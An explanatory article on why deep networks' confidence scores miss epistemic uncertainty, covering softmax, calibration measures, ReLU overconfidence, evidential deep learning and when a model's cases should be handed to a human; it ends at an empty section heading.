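# Why deep networks rarely represent their own uncertainty, and when a model should defer to a human

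## What a neural network's confidence score says and leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A deep network arranges its weights in many layers, and each layer transforms the output of the one before. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs labeled with the animal's name, and run a procedure that automatically adjusts the weights until the function gives roughly the right output for each. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Classifiers read X-rays, filter spam and detect pedestrians in front of self-driving cars.

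A classifier gives each answer a confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it attaches to that answer. People would like to use this number to decide which answers to accept and which to check. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) warns that a wrong answer at 95% confidence may go unquestioned, whereas high reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in. Whether confidence is suited to this use depends on what it measures, which in turn depends on how the network computes it.

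### From an image to a percentage

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and fox. For any photograph, the last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, including negative ones. Suppose a photograph yields 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all classes

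The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Cat therefore gets 84.4%, which is the network's confidence in that answer, while dog gets 11.4% and fox 4.2%. Language models do the same with a vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of animals, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

Softmax outputs always add up to 100%, so softmax divides the full 100% among cat, dog and fox even when the photograph shows a lorry. The outputs also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same percentages as 4, 2 and 1, so if an odd image lowered all three logits by the same amount, the confidence wouldn't change.

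Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad an output was. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss for the photograph above is 0.17 if it shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a fox. Some form of gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves the weight a small step that way, and repeats this with the next batch of examples.

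Suppose that of all photographs that look like this one, 70% show cats and 30% show dogs. A network that gives "cat" 90% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.76, and one that gives it 50% has an average loss of 0.69. The lowest possible average, 0.61, comes from giving it 70%. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, state that cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes the softmax output towards real frequencies, which is a good reason to prefer this loss.

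The rule holds for an average over the true distribution, but training uses only a finite sample from it, and for most conceivable inputs that sample contains nothing similar. Researchers call the match between confidence and accuracy calibration, and studies have disagreed about how close that match is in practice.

### One setting of the weights

When training stops, every weight has one value. Statisticians call this single setting of the weights a point estimate. People then use it as if it were the only setting the data allow, though the data almost always allow others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that deep networks are so flexible that some setting of the weights can probably represent the right answer, but it remains very uncertain which one, especially where data are sparse. They illustrate this with a query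 point in a region of the input space that has no training examples, where two decision boundaries can both fit all the training data but classify the point differently, one as red and the other as black.

A point estimate leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses and another lands heads 700 times in 1,000. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter that makes the observed data most probable and is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, gives a 70% chance of heads for both coins. The alternative is to compute a posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values given the data and a prior, which encodes what one assumed before seeing the data. With a prior that treats every bias as equally likely, formulas in Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), *Calibrated and uncertain?*, put the first coin at 67% with a standard deviation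 of 13 percentage points, and the second at 70% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. After a single toss that lands heads, maximum likelihood puts the chance of heads at 100%, while the posterior mean under the same prior is two thirds.

A network's 84.4% confidence score is like a 70% estimate for a coin reported without the number of tosses behind it. Ordinary training produces probabilities but "no information about the confidence in these probabilities" (Hüllermeier and Waegeman).

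EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019, misclassified two test photographs with high confidence, labeling one "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other "stone wall" at 88%. Two such errors prove little, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on about one in six of its 83% answers. But a user can't tell from the 83% whether the model was trained on thousands of similar images or hardly any.

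### Two kinds of uncertainty

The percentage describes what researchers call aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice), which is uncertainty about an outcome that remains even when the true probabilities are known. It omits epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek word for knowledge), which is uncertainty about which model, and so which probabilities, are right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well put the odds at 50–50, the same as for a coin toss. A dictionary can resolve their epistemic uncertainty about the word, but no book can resolve the aleatoric uncertainty about how a fair coin will land.

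Averaging the predictions of many models does not alone distinguish uncertainty about the odds from randomness in the outcome. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, the average probability of heads is one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair. To tell the two cases apart, one has to keep the separate predictions and compare how much they differ.

Suppose a hospital trains two networks separately on the same data, and each outputs the probability that a scan shows a tumour. For one scan, both networks give 50%. For another, one gives 99% and the other gives 1%. The average is 50% for both scans, so a doctor who sees only the average cannot tell the two cases apart.

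Shannon entropy makes the difference measurable. To compute it, multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. For two outcomes the entropy runs from 0 bits, when one of them is certain, to 1 bit at 50–50. At 99–1 it is 0.08 bits. The total then splits exactly in two:

total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. Average entropy is the mean entropy of their individual predictions, and is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they disagree, and is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

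| Two models' probabilities | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Mutual information here is the amount that the true outcome would reveal, on average, about which model is right. A biopsy result would almost settle which network is right in the 99%-and-1% case, but it wouldn't help choose between them in the 50%-and-50% case.

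In the last row of the table, both networks are confident and agree, but they may both be wrong, and the error would not show in any of the entropy columns. Alamri and colleagues add a term for the distance between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities, but it can be computed only in a simulation, where those probabilities are known.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the popularity of the entropy split to work by Yarin Gal and others in 2016 and 2017, which built on older methods for choosing what data to collect next. The split is still widely used, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) presents it as a standard way to measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

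Researchers agree on the algebra but disagree about what the labels mean. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner with two candidate models left, one giving an outcome probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, and close to zero if it means the number of models remaining.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the setting. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone measures the coin's position and spin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a machine-learning example in which two classes overlap when the data contain one measurement per case but separate cleanly once a second is added, so what looked like irreducible noise was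 due to a missing measurement. Some researchers conclude that the distinction is too crude to keep. Others, whom Alamri and colleagues cite, defend it on the condition that one states what is allowed to change, whether that is more data, more measurements or a richer family of models. The condition seems right, and it is also useful for deciding when to involve a human, because a human often brings measurements that the network never had.

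### When the inputs change

So far we have assumed that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, but in use they often don't. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a different source than the training data. These terms cover situations that have little in common, and a method that works in one situation may fail in another.

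Corrupted inputs are degraded versions of familiar data, such as a photograph with motion blur, a noisy scan, or a recording made over a poor line. The correct label is still among the network's options, but some of the evidence for it is lost. With enough blur, even an ideal classifier could not tell a husky from a wolf, so aleatoric uncertainty may rise along with epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore dispute an influential 2017 claim that only epistemic uncertainty grows on unfamiliar data.

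An input from a new setting can be clean and still be a problem for the model. Suppose a hospital buys a classifier developed at another hospital, where the scanners were a different make and the patients were younger. The list of diagnoses is the same and the images look normal to the staff, yet the patterns that predicted disease at the first hospital may predict it less well at the second. Even a proper posterior can mislead in this case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin that someone swaps for another partway through a series of tosses. A thousand tosses of the old coin justify a narrow estimate of its bias, but that estimate doesn't apply to the new coin.

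Some inputs belong to no known class, such as a lorry shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, or a disease that nobody had described when the training data were collected. Every answer on the list is wrong, so there is no accuracy for confidence to match, and the only good response is to give no answer. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether the categories are adequate as a third kind of uncertainty, which it calls ontological. More data about cats and dogs would not reduce this uncertainty.

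Methods that go beyond a single point estimate can still fail to show when a model has too little evidence. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on artificial two-class data with known true probabilities. All six were well calibrated, but none of the four that used neural networks produced uncertainty estimates that consistently reflected the lack of evidence at points outside the training distribution.

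The source of a network's uncertainty matters when the system can decline to answer or pass the decision to a particular person, which researchers call deferral. If the system must answer every time, the source might be irrelevant, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, because a 50% chance is the same whatever causes it. A radiologist who looks at the same blurred scan may do no better than the network, but one who has the patient's history may do much better. A specialist may also recognise a disease that was missing from the training data. The lorry that the network labelled "cat" with 99% confidence is the case that most needs a human, but its confidence score would put it last in the queue. Choosing the right cases to hand over therefore requires more information than how probable the model's answer is.

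## Why ordinary training keeps no record of what the network does not know

A network's confidence score comes with no measure of how well the training data support it. An engineer can add a second output for that purpose, but ordinary training doesn't create one. It keeps only one of the many settings of the weights that fit the data, and its loss covers only the training examples. The obvious remedy, averaging over every setting that fits, takes far too much computation.

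### One setting out of many

Each step of gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it provides no information about how many other settings would fit the data equally well, and there are usually a great many. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules without added assumptions. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, and once the weights outnumber the examples, even a two-layer network can fit any labels.

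Suppose that in a small training set, every cat is on a sofa and every dog is on a lawn. One setting of the weights separates the animals by their faces, another separates them by the background, and both label every training photograph correctly. Given a photograph of a cat on a lawn, the first network labels it "cat" and the second labels it "dog". Someone who had both networks would see the disagreement, but training produces only one of them, and it may assign 99% confidence to its label.

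Arbel and colleagues describe how a network's design favours some rules over others, so the rule that training returns isn't pure chance. A convolutional layer, for example, passes the same small filter over every part of an image, which suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame. Without such preferences, networks would not work on new photographs at all. But the preferences only help to pick one rule, and the finished weights don't record the other rules that would have fitted just as well.

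Training minimises the average loss over the training examples, with no term for any other input. The same weights process every input, so training also changes the outputs for inputs outside the training set, such as lorries or X-rays, but the loss does not measure whether those changes make sense. Many developers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce overconfidence. However, the penalty does not depend on where the training data are plentiful or missing.

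In principle, one could keep every setting and give each a say in proportion to its posterior probability:

probability of a label = the sum, over all weight settings, of (the label's probability under that setting × the setting's posterior probability)

The posterior is easy to compute for a coin, which has one unknown number and a formula for its posterior, but computing it exactly for a network is infeasible. If each weight could take only ten values, a network with 100 weights would have 10^100 settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real networks have millions or billions of weights. Even finding the posterior probability of one setting is infeasible, because it requires dividing by a sum over all of them. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes the posterior over weights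 as intractable. Approximations exist, but they often require considerable computation. This obstacle is practical, so it explains why ordinary networks lack this information but doesn't show that every network must.

### What a proper loss achieves on familiar data

On inputs that resemble the training data, a single setting of the weights can still give trustworthy probabilities. The usual explanation is that cross-entropy is a proper loss, so the true probabilities minimise it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this explanation is incomplete. The true probabilities minimise the loss over all possible functions, but training searches only the functions that one architecture can compute, and the best of those may be badly calibrated.

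Their counterexample uses logistic regression, whose logit is a linear function of its input. Half of the cases belong to class 0, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve, so between 0 and 1 it predicts class 1 with a probability above 50%, although the true probability there is exactly 50%. A model that answered 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but minimising cross-entropy produces a different model.

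What matters is whether a simple adjustment of the finished probabilities could still lower the loss. Suppose a network's 90% answers are right only 70% of the time. Replacing 90% with 70% wherever it occurs would then lower the average loss. A miscalibrated network always leaves some gain of this kind on the table, so a network with no such gain left is calibrated. For two classes and squared-error loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove that

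(calibration error)² ≤ largest available gain ≤ 2 × calibration error

If no gradual adjustment to a network's confidences lowers its expected loss by more than 0.01, its calibration error is at most 0.1. A gradual adjustment gives similar corrections to similar confidences, and the calibration error here is a smoothed measure of the gap between confidence and outcomes.

A deep network can carry out such an adjustment with a few extra layers. If developers have trained a network until extra layers no longer help, they have probably removed most of the miscalibration too. Logistic regression can't make the adjustment this way because it has no layers to add. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the link to real networks is heuristic, but it matches the history of image classifiers. Those from around 2017 fitted small data sets so closely that the training loss was a poor guide to the loss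 on new images, and they were miscalibrated. Later ones learned from data sets so large that the two losses nearly coincide.

The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplies the examples. The gain and the calibration error are both averages over that distribution, so an input it never produces has zero weight in them. If the distribution for a pet classifier contains no lorries, changing the classifier's answer for a lorry from 50% cat to 99.99% cat leaves its expected loss and calibration error unchanged. A calibrated model can also be uninformative about familiar inputs. If a model gives every photograph a probability of cat equal to the overall share of cats, it is calibrated but useless for choosing which photographs to check.

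Błasiok and colleagues find it encouraging that calibrated probabilities do not require Bayesian methods. They are right about familiar data, and calibration may be most of what a user needs where the inputs never change.

### Confidence far from the data

The loss does not constrain a network's outputs for unfamiliar inputs, so those outputs depend on the architecture. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes this dependence for ReLU networks, a very common design. A ReLU network passes the values in each layer through max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

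As long as the same values stay at zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula in which each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore divides into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions with one such formula each. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so a line extended from the all-zeros input in any direction eventually stays in one region. There, every logit changes at a constant rate along the line. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its class tends to 100%.

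The theorem holds for almost every direction. It assumes only that no two classes have the same weighted sum in any region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

If there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5 × distance)), which is 62% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. The data support the answer at 20 no better than the answer at 1, and probably less well.

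Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the problem farther away. With a divisor of 2, confidence reaches 99.995% at a distance of 40 instead of 20. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because all these answers would pass.

A radial basis function network trained with softmax and cross-entropy becomes less confident far from its training data, so neither is the cause of overconfidence there. Each logit in this network is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and each bump shrinks with the squared distance from its centre. Suppose a single bump gives "cat" a lead of 4 over "dog" at its centre and shrinks as exp(−distance²). The confidence is 98% at the centre, 81% at a distance of 1, 52% at 2 and 50% from 3 onwards. With more classes, it tends to an equal share for each. However, the network gives the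 same 50% for a distant input as for an animal that could be either. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

Hein and colleagues say the ReLU theorem "does not directly apply" to images. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so no image lies arbitrarily far away. They tested it anyway on four image classifiers, multiplying random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 28 for a classifier of house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but after they forced the pixel values back into range, each classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the inputs.

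Such images don't occur by accident, so more ordinary tests are more informative. The table gives the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. The last column is for a network that the researchers also trained to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images altered to provoke high confidence.

| Images shown | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
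|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100 other classes) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to maximise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

With ordinary training, confidence did fall on unfamiliar images. A random CIFAR-10 photograph gets higher confidence than a random house number about 85% of the time (this percentage is the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%). So confidence carries some information about unfamiliarity, and the problem is less severe with everyday pictures than the theorem implies. Still, an average confidence of 80% is far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes.

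The extra training worked very well on noise and house numbers but did nothing for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the originals. Low confidence in one part of the input space doesn't automatically spread to the rest. The theorem also still applied to the retrained network. Scaling up noise still raised its confidence to 99.9%, though the median scaling factor required was 45 instead of 8.

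The theorem doesn't cover many newer networks because they contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer, separately for each input, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Along a straight line away from the data, the values before this step keep growing, but the values after it level off. If no connection bypasses the step, the logits stay bounded. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough, and gives a way to insert it into a network when extra layers can't reduce the training loss.

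Transformers, the design behind most language models, use layer normalisation or a close variant. Their prompts also consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a prompt cannot be multiplied by 20. The theorem still holds for networks with batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, because once the network is in use, batch normalisation applies fixed averages stored from training, which amounts to one more linear step.

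Limited logits don't guarantee low confidence, though. If the gap between two classes' logits levels off at 10, the network remains 99.995% confident however far the input is from the data. Normalisation prevents confidence from growing without limit, but it adds no measure of distance from the data. It removes the overall scale, so inputs 200 and 2,000 units away may give the later layers almost identical values. Bayesian averaging over many weight settings also limits confidence far from the data.

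### Training a network to report its own ignorance

One objection is that a network might learn to estimate how little it knows, just as it can learn to recognise cats. Evidential deep learning is an attempt to do this. For each class, the network outputs a pseudo-count, which works like a number of imagined observations in favour of that class. Together the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the class probabilities.

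A uniform prior adds one head and one tail to the observed tosses, so the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 has counts of 8 and 4. The coin with 700 heads in 1,000 tosses has counts of 701 and 301, and the larger total makes its distribution narrower. A network that outputs such counts could therefore provide in one pass what a posterior provides, without averaging over weights. The hard part is finding a loss that trains the network to output the right counts.

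A network can learn ordinary probabilities from labels, because labels occur with the frequencies it has to match. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that learning a distribution over probabilities in the same way would require a sample of probabilities. No such sample can exist, because each input has only one true probability.

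Suppose Ana knows that a coin is fair, while Ben knows nothing about it and thinks every bias equally likely. Before the next toss, both give heads a 50% chance. For any given report, a loss computed from that report and the outcome of the toss therefore has the same expected value for Ana as for Ben. The same report is best for both, so no loss of this kind can lead both of them to state truthfully how uncertain they are about the bias.

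Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove a formal version of this argument for classification and for the prediction of continuous quantities. Their theorem covers two broad families of losses but, as they note, not quite all losses. The example of Ana and Ben, however, is enough to show that no loss can make the honest report the single best one. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior.

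A loss computed on pairs of outcomes for the same input could distinguish Ana from Ben, because she expects two tosses to match half of the time and he expects them to match two thirds of the time. Most data sets, however, have only one label per image.

The simplest loss for an evidential network averages the ordinary loss over the possible probabilities, weighted by the network, and it favours complete certainty about a single probability. Suppose a network gives equal weight to a 50% and a 90% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, its average cross-entropy is 0.40, but putting all the weight on the mean of 70% would reduce that to 0.36. If the coin lands tails, the same change would reduce it from 1.50 to 1.20. The loss falls in both cases, whether the network has seen 10 tosses or 10,000.

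Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, and the reported uncertainty depends on the weight λ they choose for it. In a simulation, Bengs and colleagues computed the best report for a fair coin and measured its spread in bits, from 0 for complete certainty to almost 10 for a uniform distribution. After ten tosses, the spread was 0 bits with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 bits with λ = 0.1 and 9.6 bits with λ = 1.

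For the larger values of λ, the spread shrank as tosses accumulated, but no single value gives the right spread for every coin. After 100,000 tosses, an exact posterior with a uniform prior has a spread of about 2.7 bits for a fair coin and 1.5 bits for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the simulation gave 2.7 bits for both.

When the penalty applies separately to each training example, as it does in evidential networks, more data don't help. Shen and colleagues derive the counts that minimize the main family of these losses. With the usual uniform prior, the count for each class is 1 plus the true probability of that class divided by λ. If λ is 0.01 and the true chance of "cat" is 70%, the counts are 71 for cat and 31 for dog, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. In their experiments on real data, the networks' estimates of epistemic uncertainty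 stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

Shen and colleagues also report an error in the proofs of the 2022 paper, which treat the entropy of a single-point distribution as 0 when it is minus infinity. The error affects the results about penalised losses. The argument that commitment gives a lower loss doesn't involve entropy, and the derivation by Shen and colleagues supports the negative conclusion for penalised losses in a different way. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, reach the compatible conclusion that the resulting measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative and not absolute, so they might rank inputs, but the numbers have no fixed meaning.

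Evidential deep learning still has defenders, who disagree with its critics more about what to call its output than about how that output behaves. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the method as a generalised form of Bayesian inference, in which the network learns how much each input should shift a prior over the class probabilities. Yet they accept that the method replaces the posterior over weights with a point estimate, and that its epistemic uncertainty does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

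Evidential networks are nonetheless fairly good at spotting unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the total count, which training makes large for familiar inputs but may leave small for others. The total count can therefore flag unfamiliar inputs without measuring how much evidence the network has. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection always improved as λ got smaller, even though a smaller λ only raises the target counts and adds no evidence.

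So the objection is partly right. A single network can hold a usable estimate of its own ignorance if its training supplies one. Some language models can predict whether their own answers are right, because people can check the answers and train the model on the results. For image classifiers, Shen and colleagues trained several networks on different random subsets of the data, then trained one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This last network's epistemic uncertainty did fall as the data grew, and it was best or nearly best among the evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying its own errors. But it learned its uncertainty from the disagreement among the other networks, so the method still requires training those first.

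## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Most classifiers report only a confidence score, so that score should at least match how often their answers are right. Researchers can check this on any set of labelled examples, and they have done so for many image classifiers. Networks from around 2017 were overconfident, and some recent ones are underconfident. Even a close match between confidence and accuracy is a limited guarantee.

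### How to measure the match

A classifier is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of correct answers equals the confidence:

probability that the answer is correct, given that the confidence is p = p

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This definition covers only the class the network chose, so the probabilities for the other classes can still be wrong. Stricter definitions include those probabilities but are harder to test.

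No test set contains enough answers with a confidence of exactly 83.1% to measure their accuracy. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often 15 of them, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = the sum, over all bins, of (the bin's share of the answers) × |the bin's accuracy − its average confidence|

Here is a small calculation with 100 answers and three bins.

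| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 45 | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 percentage points, or 0.07. The formula ignores the direction of each gap. Average confidence (84%) exceeds overall accuracy (79%) by 5 points, so this classifier is overconfident overall, even though it is underconfident in the lowest bin.

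A reliability diagram groups a classifier's answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the bins lie on the diagonal. It is overconfident in any bin below the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap from the diagonal may come from only a few answers.

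### What a perfect calibration score can hide

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. This forecaster has an ECE of zero, like a classifier that gives every photograph the overall share of cats as its probability, but is no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. A second forecaster also has an ECE of zero, but announces 90% on a quarter of the days, when it rains 90% of the time, and 10% on the rest, when it rains 10% of the time.

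The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. For a yes-or-no event, it is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the second scores 0.09. With more than two classes, the score adds up the squared differences across all classes. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is a proper loss.

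A single Brier score is hard to interpret, though. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that 0.15 may be close to the best possible score on a noisy task and a poor one on a predictable task. They use a standard result that splits the expected score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The irreducible loss comes from aleatoric uncertainty and remains even if a model predicts the true probabilities. The grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities differ among cases that get the same confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup might have cancer, but only 20% of those in another.

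The grouping loss matters a great deal for deferral. A model could give every answer 80% confidence while being right on 95% of familiar cases and 65% of unfamiliar ones. Out of 1,000 cases, split equally between the two, it would get 475 familiar and 325 unfamiliar cases right. Its overall accuracy would be 80%, matching its confidence, so its ECE would be zero.

Suppose a person has time to check 500 of the 1,000 cases. The model makes 200 errors, 175 of them on unfamiliar cases. Since the model gives every case the same confidence, the person can only pick at random, and will find about 100 of the errors. If they could identify the unfamiliar cases and check those, they would find all 175 of the errors there.

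If the person has time for every case and is right 90% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, the best policy is to hand over only the unfamiliar ones, which gives 925 correct answers. Handing over every case where the model's confidence is below 90% would send the person all 1,000, including the 500 on which the model is more accurate, and give 900 correct answers. With a cutoff of 75%, the model would keep every case and get 800 right.

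The Brier score for the model's 80% answers is 0.16. If the model had reported each group's actual accuracy, 95% for one and 65% for the other, the score would have been 0.1375. The difference of 0.0225 is the grouping loss. It equals 0.15 squared, because each group's accuracy is 15 points from 80%. Adjusting the confidence scores cannot remove this loss, because any formula that takes only the confidence as input returns the same output for every 80% answer.

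A badly calibrated model could be more useful to the person than a well-calibrated one, because ranking the likely errors and getting the percentages right are separate abilities. If the model gave familiar cases 99% confidence and unfamiliar ones 90%, its ECE would be 0.145, but the person would know which 500 cases to check.

Nobody knows the true probability for each real photograph, so researchers can't compute the grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They divide cases with similar confidence into groups by their other features and compare accuracy across the groups. If the 70% answers are right 60% of the time in one group and 80% in another, the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. They found such differences in pretrained networks for both images and text, especially under distribution shift.

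Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured a case very similar to the invented one. They trained networks to sort photographs into 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus, using only some of the subtypes in each category. They then tested the networks on new photographs of those subtypes and on 3,872 subtypes missing from training, which also belonged to the 25 categories. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, accuracy was 91% on the familiar subtypes and 61% on the new ones, while average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.025 to 0.217.

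The network's confidence did fall, so it was of some use as a warning, but it fell only about a third as much as accuracy. It dropped by 11 points on clean images of unfamiliar kinds of animals or objects, compared with 19 points when Su and colleagues blurred and otherwise corrupted the familiar photographs until accuracy had fallen by the same amount.

Overconfidence was worst for categories with few subtypes in training, whereas dogs, with 117 subtypes, stayed calibrated. On plant and animal photographs, with 3,427 species in training, accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points on new species. All these networks started from random weights. Starting from a network already trained on a large photo collection reduced the increase in expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.192 to 0.128, so broader training data only partly help.

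### Overconfidence in 2017 and a one-number correction

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

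Guo and colleagues explain this overconfidence through the training loss, cross-entropy. Once a network labels almost every training photograph correctly, it can't reduce its errors much further, but it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. Going from 99% to 99.9% on a correct answer cuts the loss for that photograph from 0.010 to 0.001. On new photographs, where some answers are wrong, the extra confidence is unjustified. Late in the training of one ResNet, Guo and colleagues saw its error rate on test images fall from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same images rose. They also found more overconfidence in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with batch normalisation or less weight decay, but did not claim to have established the causes.

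They also compared ways to correct the confidence of a finished network, and the simplest, temperature scaling, worked best on images. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox give "cat" a confidence of 84% without correction, 63% with T = 2, and 98% with T = 0.5. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

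Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced the ECE from 0.055 to 0.019. A more flexible correction, which mixes the logits of all the classes and needs about 10,000 parameters for CIFAR-100, overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ECE on that dataset to 0.255. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so its success suggests that most of the measured error was uniform overconfidence, which is easy to fix. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples and the test examples come from the same distribution.

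### Better calibration, then underconfidence

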